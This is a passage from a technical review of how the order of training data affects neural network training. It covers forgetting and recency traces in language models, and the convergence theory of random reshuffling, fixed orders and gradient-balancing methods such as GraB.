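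The trace's half-life grew as training continued, so the fading did not follow a single exponential curve. On average, the trace was at 68% of its peak 1,000–2,000 updates after the insertion, 39% after 4,000–6,000, and 19% after 12,000–16,000. The first figure corresponds to a half-life of about 2,700 updates, but the fall from 39% to 19%, roughly a halving, took about 9,000. The falling learning rate would produce this slowdown, and so would a mixture of directions that fade at different speeds.

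Even with this balance, some texts may fade less than others. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared sequences that Pythia models can recite word for word, separating those with more than five copies in the training data from those with at most five. For the heavily repeated sequences, updates from other data tended to push the model away from the memorized text, so the model needed repeated exposure to it. For the rare ones, the other updates were on average nearly at right angles and did little damage. The one-weight model leaves out this exception. The evidence is indirect, because Eichin and colleagues simulated updates at saved checkpoints and did not locate the training steps at which the sequences had occurred.

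### Training order in a model's activations

Training order can also leave a trace unrelated to how well a model recalls its data. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a trace in a language model's activations, the internal values it computes for a given input.

The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so the model could not draw on what it had learned in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each. Then they asked the model questions about the aliases, such as what an alias means, in wording that had not appeared in fine-tuning, and averaged the activations for each group.

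In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that this shared direction already existed in the pretrained model, since one created by fine-tuning would probably have differed between runs.

Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether individual aliases could be told apart. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations, to tell which of two stages an alias came from, then tested them on aliases not used to train the probes. The probes were over 90% accurate at distinguishing the first stage from the last, and less accurate for neighbouring stages, especially early ones. After further fine-tuning,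 a model trained in two stages could name the right stage for about 80% of aliases left out of that fine-tuning. The researchers do not claim that models use this information unless trained to.

To test whether the direction depends on when an alias first appeared in training or when it last appeared, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a seventh stage that repeated one of the six groups. That group moved to the most recent end of the line, which suggests that the direction depends on the last appearance. Neighbouring groups sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed. A group trained for 15 epochs also moved further towards the recent end than one trained for five.

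A different seventh stage complicates this reading. The model trained for 30 epochs on all six groups shuffled together, so every group was equally recent. The averages moved closer together but kept their original order. The probe's accuracy at telling the first group from the sixth fell from over 90% to about 63% (chance is 50%). With more natural aliases and more varied sentences, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%.

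Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore hesitate to call the signal plain recency. They considered whether it reflects the average time of all exposures instead, but the groups' averages should keep converging as mixed training continues, whereas probe accuracy levelled off after the first few epochs. Confidence does not fully explain the signal either. When they matched the groups on activation size, prediction certainty and similar statistics, most of the probes' accuracy remained. Probes detected no such signal in models that trained on mixed data from the start.

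The trace may have persisted because it lies in directions that the mixed data barely constrain. The mixed stage had about 15,000 updates, compared with about 400 in each original stage, and that many updates would have erased any difference with a half-life of 69 steps. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove a distinction that does not affect the loss. Their experiments cover fine-tuning on artificial facts, in models with at most 8 billion weights, and do not show whether the order of pretraining leaves the same kind of trace.

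### Recovery before a document returns

When training documents repeat in the same order, a model can improve on a document at a time when it would be expected to forget that document. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Pythia model with a billion weights on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten updates on each. They went through the articles five times in the same order.

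During the first pass, the loss on article 1 fell while the model trained on it, then rose as the model trained on the other articles. During the second pass, the loss rose only until about article 60 and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to article 1, the loss had fallen by more than half of the amount it had risen since the last exposure. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. When they shuffled the other articles in each pass, the loss on article 1 kept rising until the model trained on that article again.

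The model never received two articles in the same input, so it could learn their order only through the weight updates. Yang and colleagues found that articles close together in the sequence came to have similar effects on the weights, so training on one also lowered the loss on its neighbours. The effect was almost equally strong for earlier and later neighbours, which suggests that the model learned similarity between neighbours more than it learned to predict what comes next. Over repeated passes, the output-layer weights moved in a spiral, making one turn per pass, and came back near their earlier position just before each article returned.

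The effect was stronger in larger models and also appeared in some image classifiers. It was weaker with fewer updates per article, and with only one it was slight and required a higher learning rate. Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small mathematical model, but that model does not explain why it is strongest in language models.

Even with anticipatory recovery, the loss on an article is lowest just after the model trains on it, so the recency effect remains. But the recovery shows that how well the model does on an example depends on both the number of steps since that example last appeared and the order of the examples in between.

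A fixed order therefore has an advantage when performance on the next item matters. Yang and colleagues measured the loss on each article just before training on it, from the second pass onwards. For the billion-weight model, the loss averaged 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with reshuffling. They tested on the same articles they trained on, so these losses don't measure performance on new text.

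### When early data has lasting effects

An early example can also have a permanent effect by determining which solution training reaches. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters. They gave it data with three natural groups but allowed only two clusters, so it had to merge two of the groups. A single unusual point in the initial data determined which two, and adding more data did not reverse the choice. An attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the point had been present. Because they designed the dataset to produce this effect, the result shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

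Poor early data can have a lasting effect on a neural network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones. The networks recovered if the blurred phase was short, but if it went on too long, their final accuracy stayed lower even after many epochs on sharp pictures. Starting with upside-down pictures caused no comparable lasting damage, so the effect depends on what the early data lacks. Blurring removes the fine detail that a network's first layers normally learn to detect, while turning a picture upside down preserves it.

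Early training can have a lasting effect even when the early data is not defective. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then continued on all of it. This network was less accurate on new images than one trained on the full dataset from random weights, although both fitted the training data about equally well. If only recency mattered, the two would have differed little, because the second phase was long and included every example. Ash and Adams removed most of the difference by shrinking the weights and adding a little noise before the second phase. Reinforcement learning researchers use a related remedy, resetting part of an agent's network.

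Early exposure to data can also help a model retain it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mixing some of the later fine-tuning data into pretraining made models forget that data less during further fine-tuning. The researchers could not control the pretraining data of OLMo 2 7B, so they treated examples with low loss before fine-tuning as already familiar. Among examples that the model handled equally well after fine-tuning, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much in the next round of training. Low loss is only a proxy for early exposure, since a text can also have low loss because it resembles many others.

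## Shuffling compared with independent random sampling

Independent random sampling misses about 37% of a large dataset in each epoch's worth of steps and repeats other examples, so the average gradient over those steps is noisy. Shuffling uses each example once per pass, which removes most of that noise by the end of the pass.

### How gradient errors cancel over a pass

Imagine that the weights stood still for an epoch. Each example's gradient differs from the average gradient by some error, and over the whole dataset these errors sum to zero. A permutation includes every error exactly once, so the total returns to zero at the end of the pass. The total from independent draws keeps growing. Li (2026), in *Centered Permutation Prefixes for SGD with Random Reshuffling*, gives the exact size of the total under a random permutation. If $V$ is the average squared error of one gradient, the expected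 squared total after $m$ of $n$ examples is

$$\frac{m(n-m)}{n-1}\,V$$

compared with $mV$ for independent draws. For 1,000 examples and $V=1$, the typical (root-mean-square) totals are:

| Examples used so far | Random permutation | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 500 | 15.8 | 22.4 |
| 900 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 |

In real training the weights change during the epoch, so the cancellation is incomplete. The remainder comes mainly from the double sum over pairs of batches, which shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

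The one-weight toy network from earlier, extended to $n$ examples, shows how much remains. Half of the examples pull the weight towards 1 and half towards −1. The table gives the weight's average squared distance from 0 at the end of an epoch, derived algebraically for $\eta n$ well below 1 and a run long enough that the starting weight no longer matters. The last column uses $\eta = 1/(nK)$ for a run of $K$ epochs, which is about the smallest learning rate that removes the starting error, apart from a logarithmic factor.

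| Scheme | Squared distance from the minimum | With $\eta = 1/(nK)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | $\eta/2$ | $1/(2nK)$ |
| Random reshuffling | $\eta^3n^2/24$ | $1/(24nK^3)$ |
| Single shuffle | $\eta^2n/12$ | $1/(12nK^2)$ |
| Fixed order, all of one kind first | $\eta^2n^2/16$ | $1/(16K^2)$ |

With 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.001, the typical distance is 0.022 for independent draws and 0.0006 for random reshuffling. A single shuffle gives 0.003, because it repeats the same small error in every epoch and the errors add up. With random reshuffling, the errors vary in direction and partly cancel between epochs. The two-block order also repeats its error, but that error is much larger, so it gives 0.025, slightly worse than independent draws.

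Reshuffling loses almost all of this advantage when $\eta n$ is large. At a learning rate of 0.1, the typical distance is 0.21 with reshuffling and 0.23 with independent draws. At that rate, the weight depends mostly on the last twenty or so examples, and twenty examples from a shuffled list of a hundred are similar to twenty independent draws.

### Rates for many epochs

General theorems cover classes of loss functions. A loss is smooth with constant $L$ if moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$, which limits the curvature to $L$. It is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so the curvature is never negative. It is strongly convex if the curvature is at least some $\mu > 0$ in every direction. The condition number $\kappa = L/\mu$ is the ratio of the largest possible curvature to the smallest, and a problem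 with a large $\kappa$ is called ill-conditioned. The learning rate must be below about $2/L$ because of the steepest direction, and at that rate removing most of the error in the flattest direction takes on the order of $\kappa$ steps.

The table below gives the known error rates when the total loss is strongly convex and each example's loss is smooth and convex. The error is the expected gap between the loss reached and the lowest possible loss. The rates omit constants, logarithms and the condition number, and the permutation rates hold only when the number of epochs is large.

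| Scheme | Smooth and strongly convex | Strongly convex and quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with replacement | $1/(nK)$ | $1/(nK)$ |
| Random reshuffling | $1/(nK^2)$ | $1/(nK)^2 + 1/(nK^3)$ |
| Single shuffle | $1/(nK^2)$ | $1/(nK^2)$ |
| Fixed order, worst case | $1/K^2$ | $1/K^2$ |

With 1,000 examples and 100 epochs, the middle column gives $10^{-5}$ for independent draws, $10^{-7}$ for both random shuffles and $10^{-4}$ for a bad fixed order. A bad fixed order beats independent draws only when there are more epochs than examples.

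*Permutation-Based SGD* (Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos, 2021) points out that reshuffling every epoch improves the rate over a single shuffle on quadratic losses but not on strongly convex losses in general. In a quadratic loss the curvature is the same everywhere, as in the one-weight network. The extra term $1/(nK)^2$ appears when different examples have different curvatures. It comes from the missing self-products that Smith and colleagues described as an implicit penalty, whose absence shifts the average result slightly away from the minimum. If the curvature can also jump as the weights move, the guarantee for reshuffling is the same as for a single shuffle.

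Proving that shuffling has any advantage took a long time, because the examples left in an epoch depend on the ones already used. HaoChen and Sra (2018), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs*, gave the first proof for a finite number of epochs. For $n$ examples and $K$ epochs, they proved a rate of $1/(nK)^2 + 1/K^3$ for strongly convex losses with smoothly changing curvature. Ignoring constants, this is better than the $1/(nK)$ rate of independent sampling once $K$ exceeds about $\sqrt{n}$, or about 32 epochs for 1,000 examples.

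Such a rate is an upper bound, a guarantee that the error is no larger. Showing that the guarantee cannot improve requires a lower bound, which is usually a specific problem on which the method does no better. Safran and Shamir's *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (2019) supplied lower bounds for all three permutation schemes, and these match the right-hand column of the table. Cha, Lee and Yun (2023), in *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD*, included the condition number. Their lower bound for random reshuffling at a constant learning rate is of order

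$$\frac{L}{\mu^2 nK^2}\ \text{ if } K \gtrsim \kappa, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu nK}\ \text{ if } K \lesssim \kappa$$

where $\gtrsim$ and $\lesssim$ ignore constant factors. The second expression is also the rate for independent draws. Dividing one by the other shows that, in the worst case, reshuffling reduces the error by a factor of about $K/\kappa$. For a condition number of 200, a run of 1,000 epochs gains a factor of five, and a run of 100 epochs gains nothing.

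### The few-epoch problem

Older proofs approximate an epoch by one step of full gradient descent, so they work only for very small learning rates. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) explains that an epoch over $n$ examples at learning rate $\eta$ corresponds to a full step with learning rate $n\eta$. This must stay below about $2/L$, so the proofs needed $\eta$ to be of order $1/(nL)$ or less. With a million examples and $L=1$, that is about one millionth.

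A run of only a few epochs cannot use such small steps, because removing the starting error in the flattest direction within $nK$ steps requires a learning rate of at least about $1/(\mu nK)$. Both conditions can hold only if $K$ is at least about $L/\mu$, the condition number. Kim and colleagues give this conflict as the reason earlier guarantees held only for many epochs.

Safran and Shamir (2021), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems*, showed that the limit is real and not just a weakness of the proofs, at least in the worst case and at a constant learning rate. Their example for a single shuffle needs only two weights. One weight has a flat loss that is the same for every example. The other has a steep loss, and half of the examples pull it one way and half the other way. Removing the error in the flat weight within a few epochs requires a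 large learning rate. At that rate, the early updates in each epoch have almost no effect on the steep weight by the end of the epoch, as in the one-weight network at a learning rate of 0.1, so the cancellation is lost. A similar example with a third weight covers random reshuffling.

They also simulated these examples with 500 components and a condition number of 200, averaging 100 runs at each setting. Shuffling had a clear advantage only when the number of epochs exceeded the condition number, and independent draws sometimes did almost as well up to 300 epochs. Reshuffling every epoch did not clearly beat a single shuffle until about 1,000 epochs. The remaining error was below $10^{-5}$ by the time shuffling had a clear advantage.

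Safran and Shamir add that a run with more epochs than the condition number could use ordinary gradient descent, whose error falls exponentially at that point. SGD is most useful in shorter runs, where shuffling has no advantage in the worst case. However, their worst-case examples contain only very flat and very steep directions, and Safran and Shamir expect shuffling to help after fewer epochs on quadratic problems in which most directions have similar curvature.

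A fixed order can do much worse than independent sampling. Kim and colleagues proved three lower bounds for fixed-order training with a constant learning rate and fewer epochs than the condition number. Here $G$ measures how far individual gradients can differ from the average.

| Losses of the individual examples | Error is at least of order |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex, all with the same curvature | $G^2/(\mu K)$ |
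| Strongly convex, with different curvatures | $(LG^2/\mu^2)\min\{1, \kappa^2/K^4\}$ |
| Some not convex | $(G^2/L)\left(1 + \kappa/(2nK)\right)^n$, up to a cap set by the starting distance |

The first bound is $n$ times the guarantee for independent draws, so with 1,000 examples it is 1,000 times as large. The second bound does not fall until the number of epochs $K$ exceeds about $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. In the construction used for this bound, the minima of the individual losses form a regular polygon, and the fixed order moves the weights in a circle at a constant distance from the true minimum. In the third bound, the factor in brackets is approximately $e^{\kappa/(2K)}$ for large $n$. With a condition number of 100, this factor is about 150 at ten epochs and 22,000 at five.

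In simulations of the third construction, the error grew very large under the fixed order, while the other permutation schemes remained stable. The bounds therefore describe a risk for data left in its stored order and do not apply to random shuffles. Some carefully chosen fixed orders can also beat independent draws in this regime.

### Liu's theorem for larger learning rates

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, $\mu$ can be zero and the condition number infinite, so a requirement for more than $\kappa$ epochs would rule out every run. The older guarantees for this case instead required a learning rate of at most about $1/(nL)$. Liu removed the factor of $n$ from this limit. If every example's loss is convex and smooth with constant $L$, and $\eta$ is at most $1/(6L)$, the expected error of random reshuffling is at most of order

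$$\frac{D^2}{\eta nK} + \min\{1,\ \eta nL\}\;\eta\sigma^2$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared gradient of the individual examples at the minimum. The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second is the noise from using one example at a time. For independent draws the noise term is $\eta\sigma^2$, so reshuffling multiplies it by $\eta nL$ when that product is below 1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The guarantee applies to the weights averaged over the run, not to the final weights.

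The proof is difficult because the next example's loss is a biased estimate of the average loss over the dataset. At step $i$ of an epoch, the weights have already adapted to the previous $i-1$ examples but not to the next one, so its loss tends to be higher than that average.

To bound this difference, Liu compares the real run with an imagined one that swaps the next example with the example at an earlier position $j$. In the imagined run, the weights at step $i$ have already been trained on the real run's next example. Liu takes the expected change in that example's loss between the two runs for each earlier position. The sum of these changes, divided by $n$, equals the bias exactly.

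The two runs separate at position $j$, by at most $\eta$ times the difference between two gradients, and then train on the same examples until step $i$. On a smooth convex loss with a learning rate of at most $2/L$, a shared step never moves the runs further apart, because the factor $1-\eta h$ stays between −1 and 1. So the gap at step $i$ is no larger than the initial gap, however many steps lie in between. Older proofs instead bounded how far the weights could move during an epoch, and that distance grows with $n$.

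### What the tuned bounds give

With the best constant learning rate for each method, the bound for independent draws becomes

$$\frac{LD^2}{nK} + \frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

and the bound for random reshuffling becomes

$$\frac{LD^2}{nK} + \min\left\{\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{nK}},\ \left(\frac{L\sigma^2D^4}{nK^2}\right)^{1/3}\right\}$$

The older bound for reshuffling had $LD^2/K$ as its first term and always used the cube root. With $n=1{,}000$ and $L$, $D$ and $\sigma$ all equal to 1, the three bounds are:

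| Epochs | Independent draws | Reshuffling, older bound | Reshuffling, Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 8,000 | 0.00035 | 0.00038 | 0.00025 |
| 64,000 | 0.00013 | 0.00008 | 0.00006 |

In the older theory, the bound for reshuffling at ten epochs was twelve times worse than the bound for independent draws. Under Liu's theorem, the two methods have the same bound up to 1,000 epochs, and reshuffling has the better bound after that.

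These figures are upper bounds with the constants left out, not predictions of the error. Including the proof's factors of 6 and 51 raises the best reshuffling guarantee at 1,000 epochs from 0.001 to about 0.023. Differences as small as the one between 0.00035 and 0.00038 are therefore meaningless, and the order in which the methods improve with $K$ matters more than any single entry.

The crossover comes at $K = nL^2D^2/\sigma^2$ epochs, which here equals $n$, the number of training examples, so a dataset of a million examples would need a million epochs to reach it. The crossover comes earlier when gradients are noisier. With $\sigma = 10$, the dataset of 1,000 reaches it after ten epochs. For most realistic runs, the theorem removes a reason to think shuffling might be slower, but does not prove that it is faster.

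### Lower bounds and final weights

Comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which method is better, because either bound might be loose. *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026), an extended version of the same work, adds lower bounds for both methods. For learning rates up to $1/L$, they match the upper bounds apart from constants, provided that $K\eta nL$ is at least 1, so the comparison now covers the true worst cases of the two methods. The extended version also raises the limit on the learning rate from $1/(6L)$ to just below $2/L$.

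Reshuffling can do worse than independent sampling on some problems, even though its worst case is better. De Sa (2020) constructed a problem with four examples and three weights on which independent draws eventually reach the minimum exactly, while random reshuffling never does. Some sequence of draws with repeats leads exactly to the minimum, and independent sampling eventually produces it, but no series of permutations contains such a sequence. Liu replies that this result concerns the final weights on one problem, whereas his theorem concerns the averaged weights on the worst problem in a class. The example also matters little in practice, because reshuffling's error on it is so small that measuring it requires exact arithmetic, as Safran and Shamir note.

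Most training runs keep the final weights, or an average of only the last few checkpoints, so a guarantee for the average over the whole run does not directly cover them. *Large-Step Last-Iterate Convergence of Random-Reshuffling Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proves almost the same bound for the final weights, with extra logarithmic factors. The proof requires a learning rate of at most $1/(1024L(1+\log nK))$. For a million examples, ten epochs and $L=1$, this limit is about 1/17,500, far larger than $1/n$, which is one millionth. For 1,000 examples, the large constant makes the limit stricter than $1/n$, so the result matters mainly for large datasets.

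On strongly convex problems, Li extends the faster rate for quadratics, $1/(nK)^2 + 1/(nK^3)$, to any loss whose curvature, averaged over the examples, changes smoothly, even if the losses on individual examples are non-convex. At a constant learning rate, however, the theorem requires at least $128\kappa^2\log(nK)$ epochs. With 1,000 examples and a condition number $\kappa$ of only 10, that is nearly 250,000 epochs.

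A second theorem by Li uses a decreasing learning rate and applies from the first epoch, provided every example's loss is convex and the weights stay within a bounded region. It does not contradict Safran and Shamir's result for few epochs, because their lower bounds assume a constant learning rate and Li's bound omits factors that depend on the condition number. Those factors matter on ill-conditioned problems.

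### Neural networks, Adam and single-pass training

Liu's proof does not apply to neural networks, because it requires that shared steps never move two runs further apart. In a network with hidden layers, shared steps often move them further apart, as in Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment.

Some theorems cover non-convex losses. According to Rajput and colleagues, earlier work proved that random reshuffling is faster than independent draws on such losses if the target error is small enough, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Kim and colleagues credit Koloskova and colleagues with a non-convex bound that does not require many epochs. Such guarantees usually concern the size of the gradient. A network with a small gradient can still have a high loss, and a network with a low training loss can still have poor accuracy on new data.

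Learning rates used in practice may also be too large for shuffling to have the proven advantage. In Smith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the best learning rate times the number of batches per epoch was about 24. Even if Liu's bound applied there, with batches in place of examples, $\min\{1, \eta nL\}$ would equal 1 unless $L$ were below 1/24. When the minimum equals 1, the bound is the same for shuffling and for independent draws.

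The theorems discussed here analyse plain SGD, with one learning rate for all weights. Under Adam, the order of the examples also affects the step sizes. Safran and Shamir do not analyse adaptive methods or momentum (which carries part of each step into the next). The theorems also assume perfectly random permutations, which loading software for very large datasets only approximates. They do not address the loss of privacy from shuffling.

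In single-pass pretraining, $K=1$, so there are no later epochs over which shuffling's advantage could build up. According to Safran and Shamir, Shamir proved in 2016 that for one epoch the error's dependence on $n$ is no worse with shuffling than with independent sampling, but this result does not show that shuffling is better.

The theory is also about loss on the training set, while developers of language models want low loss on new text. If the training documents are independent samples from a source, each unused document gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for new text from that source. Drawing with replacement would use some steps on repeats and leave other documents unused. This is a practical reason to make a single shuffled pass, but it does not depend on gradient errors cancelling and does not favour one random permutation over another.

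## Orders that converge faster than random shuffling

A well-chosen order can keep the running sum of gradient errors small throughout each epoch, while random shuffling brings it back to zero only at the end.

### Keeping the running sum small

Li, Lyu and Liu (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations*, derive the benefit from the earlier double sum over pairs of examples. They split every gradient in it into the average gradient $\bar g$ and an error. The part of the double sum that contains the errors has a size of at most

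$$\eta^2 L n\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \max_{k}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(g_{\pi(i)}-\bar g\big)\Big\|$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the example in position $i$ and $\phi$ is the largest running sum of the epoch. Suppose that half of 1,000 examples have an error of 1 and the other half an error of −1. Sorting them gives $\phi = 500$, while strict alternation gives $\phi = 1$. Real gradients have many entries and rarely cancel in such neat pairs, so finding a good order is harder. Mathematicians call this the herding problem.

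### Greedy selection

The obvious greedy method picks, at each step, the remaining example that brings the running sum closest to zero. Lu, Guo and De Sa (2022) argue in *GraB* that this method can let the running sum grow in proportion to $n$, while a random order keeps it to about $\sqrt n$. Their example has equal numbers of the vectors (1, 1) and (4, −2). The greedy method takes every (1, 1) first, because adding another (1, 1) always leaves a shorter sum than adding a (4, −2).

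The example works only with raw gradients. The greedy method, as Lu and colleagues define it, first subtracts the mean, which here is (2.5, −0.5). This makes the two kinds of vector exact opposites, and the method then alternates between them.

With the mean subtracted, the greedy method can't do much worse than a random order. The remaining errors add up to minus the running sum, so on average they point back towards zero. Averaging over the remaining choices shows that the squared running sum never exceeds $nV/2$, where $V$ is again the average squared error of one gradient. This limit is about twice the expected squared sum halfway through a random order.

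Greedy selection can still be no better than shuffling. For example, a set of vectors might contain 50 copies of (1, 0), 25 of (−1, 15) and 25 of (−1, −15), which sum to zero. Greedy selection uses all 50 short vectors first, although they point the same way, and the running sum reaches a length of 51. In a random order, the sum typically has a length of about 54 halfway through. Interleaving the three kinds keeps it at or below 15.

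### Gradient balancing step by step

GraB, short for gradient balancing, replaces the search with an easier task. It gives each vector a plus or minus sign as it arrives, so that the signed sum stays small. During each epoch, the training code does the following for every example:

1. It computes the example's gradient, which it also uses for the normal weight update.
2. It subtracts the average gradient of the previous epoch, since the current average is not available until the epoch ends.
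3. It chooses a plus sign if adding the result to the signed sum gives a shorter vector than subtracting it, and a minus sign otherwise. It then updates the signed sum.
4. It puts a plus example in the next free place at the front of the next epoch's order, and a minus example in the next free place at the back.

The next epoch therefore starts with the plus examples in their previous order and ends with the minus examples in reverse order. This method uses gradients from the previous epoch and assumes they have not changed much.

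To see why this helps, suppose that the errors sum to zero, the old running sum never exceeds $H$ and the signed sum never exceeds $A$. Adding these two sums doubles every plus vector and cancels every minus vector, so the running sum of the plus vectors alone never exceeds $(H+A)/2$. Subtracting them gives the same limit for the minus vectors in their old order. The limit still holds when the new order reverses the minus vectors, because the running sum then equals minus the total of the unused vectors, which are the minus vectors that came earliest in the old order.

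For example, take the vectors 3, 1, −2 and −2, with ties counted as plus:

| Vector | Signed sum if added | Signed sum if subtracted | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −3 | + |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | − |
| −2 | 0 | 4 | + |
| −2 | −2 | 2 | + |

The new order is 3, −2, −2, 1. The running sums were 3, 4, 2, 0 and are now 3, 1, −1, 0, so the largest has fallen from 4 to 3. The lowest possible maximum is 2, which the order 1, −2, 3, −2 achieves.

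A second round gives every vector a plus sign and leaves the order unchanged. Lu and colleagues' published rule counts ties as minus, and under that rule the second round produces the order −2, 3, −2, 1, whose largest running sum is 2 in absolute value. Balancing can improve an order without finding the best one.

The convergence proof uses a different, randomized sign rule by Alweiss, Liu and Sawhney (2021). For vectors of length at most 1, the rule keeps every entry of the signed sum below $30\log(nd/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the number of weights. For 50,000 examples, a million weights and a 1% chance of failure, the limit is about 880. The running sum of a random order is typically at most 112 halfway through, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger datasets. Lu and colleagues used the simpler rule in their main experiments because it needs no tuning.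 The two rules gave similar results on artificial vectors after ten rounds.

### Memory and computation

The greedy method stores a gradient for every example, whereas GraB keeps only the signed sum and two averages. The difference is large even for a small classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 weights and 60,000 training images:

| | Greedy selection | GraB |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory | $n$ gradients | 3 vectors the size of a gradient |
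| For the digit classifier | 1.9 gigabytes | 94 kilobytes |
| Choices compared per epoch | About $n^2/2$ | $n$ sign choices |
| For the digit classifier | 1.8 billion | 60,000 |

GraB also needs gradients for single examples or small groups, but training libraries usually return only the gradient for a whole batch. Reordering whole batches would leave fewer items to balance, which would weaken the benefit. Lu and colleagues instead split each batch into smaller pieces, balanced the gradient of each piece, and updated the weights once per batch.

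### Convergence rates

For smooth losses that need not be convex, the theorems bound the average squared gradient over $K$ epochs. Without logarithms, and with the constants set to 1, the bounds are

$$\text{reshuffling: } \frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{n^{1/3}K^{2/3}}, \qquad \text{GraB: } \frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{(nK)^{2/3}}$$

For 1,000 examples, the second term is ten times smaller with GraB. However, the shared $1/K$ term is the larger term in both bounds until there are more epochs than examples. After 100 epochs, the bounds are 0.015 for reshuffling and 0.010 for GraB. The ratio between them reaches about five only after a million epochs.

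The advantage is larger under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, where the gradient can be small only if the loss is close to its lowest value. All strongly convex losses satisfy this condition. Once the number of epochs exceeds roughly the condition number, GraB's bound is $1/(nK)^2$, which is $n$ times smaller than the bound of $1/(nK^2)$ for reshuffling.

That advantage is smaller where Li's faster rate for plain reshuffling applies, because that rate is only $1+n/K$ times GraB's. With $n = 1{,}000$ examples and $K = 100$ epochs, the ratio is 11 instead of 1,000.

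### Experiments with GraB

Lu and colleagues tested GraB on four kinds of task: the digit classifier on MNIST, a small image network (LeNet) on CIFAR-10, a two-layer language model on the two million words of WikiText-2, and BERT-Tiny on two tasks from the GLUE language benchmark. They tuned the other methods but gave GraB the settings they had chosen for reshuffling.

GraB generally lowered both training and validation loss faster than reshuffling. A single shuffle did worst on every task. Greedy selection made similar progress per epoch but took longer to run, and it ran out of memory on BERT-Tiny. Lu and colleagues estimated that GraB used less than 1% of the greedy method's memory.

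An order that GraB found in one epoch worked poorly when kept for the rest of training. The final order from a complete run worked about as well as GraB for retraining the digit classifier from the start, but not for retraining the CIFAR-10 network. The digit classifier's loss is convex, so both runs approach the same minimum. When a network is retrained, it can approach a different minimum, where the gradients differ and a different order works better.

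Li and colleagues give a bound on how quickly GraB improves the order. The squared running sum in one epoch is at most 3/5 of its value in the previous epoch, plus 1/50 of its value in the epoch before that, plus terms for the gradient sizes and a fixed minimum. Without the gradient terms and the fixed minimum, the bound would fall by a factor of 1,000 in about 15 epochs. The order may improve faster than the bound guarantees, but the poor result after one epoch is consistent with gradual improvement.

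Their analysis also covers pair balancing, which assigns a sign to the difference between two consecutive gradients and puts one example near the front of the order and the other near the back. The subtraction cancels the average gradient, so the method does not need an estimate of it from the previous epoch. Lu and colleagues' code already included pair balancing, but Li and colleagues proved the first convergence bound for it. Cooper and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to training spread over several machines.

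### The limit for any order

Rajput and colleagues use a two-weight example to show why even the best order leaves some error. The two losses are $\frac{x^2}{2}-x+y$ and $\frac{y^2}{2}-y+x$, so their average has its minimum at (0, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, an epoch that starts there ends at (0, 0.01) in one order and at (0.01, 0) in the other. Both orders push the sum of the weights upwards, so alternating between them cannot keep the weights at the minimum.

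Rajput and colleagues prove that, for a model with a single weight, some sequence of permutations, one per epoch, makes the error fall exponentially with the number of epochs if every example's loss is convex and its curvature changes smoothly.

Cha and colleagues proved a general limit for strongly convex problems. However the code chooses its permutations, some problem with four weights leaves an error of at least order

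$$\frac{L\nu^2}{\mu^2n^2K^2}$$

at any constant learning rate, where $\nu$ limits how far one example's gradient can be from the average. GraB's bound has the same dependence on $n$ and $K$, so no other way of choosing permutations can improve on that dependence. Cha and colleagues also match the dependence on the condition number, but only in extreme cases where some examples have non-convex losses. With 1,000 examples, this requires a condition number of at least 8,000 and more than 22 million epochs.

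The optimality result also assumes that the number of weights, $d$, stays fixed as the dataset grows. In the worst case, the smallest achievable running sum grows with $\sqrt d$. GraB's bound contains the square of this sum, so the bound is of order $d/(nK)^2$. Once there are as many weights as examples, this bound is no better than the $1/(nK^2)$ bound for reshuffling. Many neural networks have far more weights than examples. Their gradients may vary mainly in a few directions, which would make balancing easier, but the theorem does not assume this. Cha and colleagues leave open whether another method could avoid the dependence on $d$.

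### Reversing and shuffling in blocks

A simpler method, FlipFlop, needs no gradient information. It reverses the previous epoch's order in every second epoch, as in the sequence Smith and colleagues described. This roughly evens out the recency effect over two epochs.

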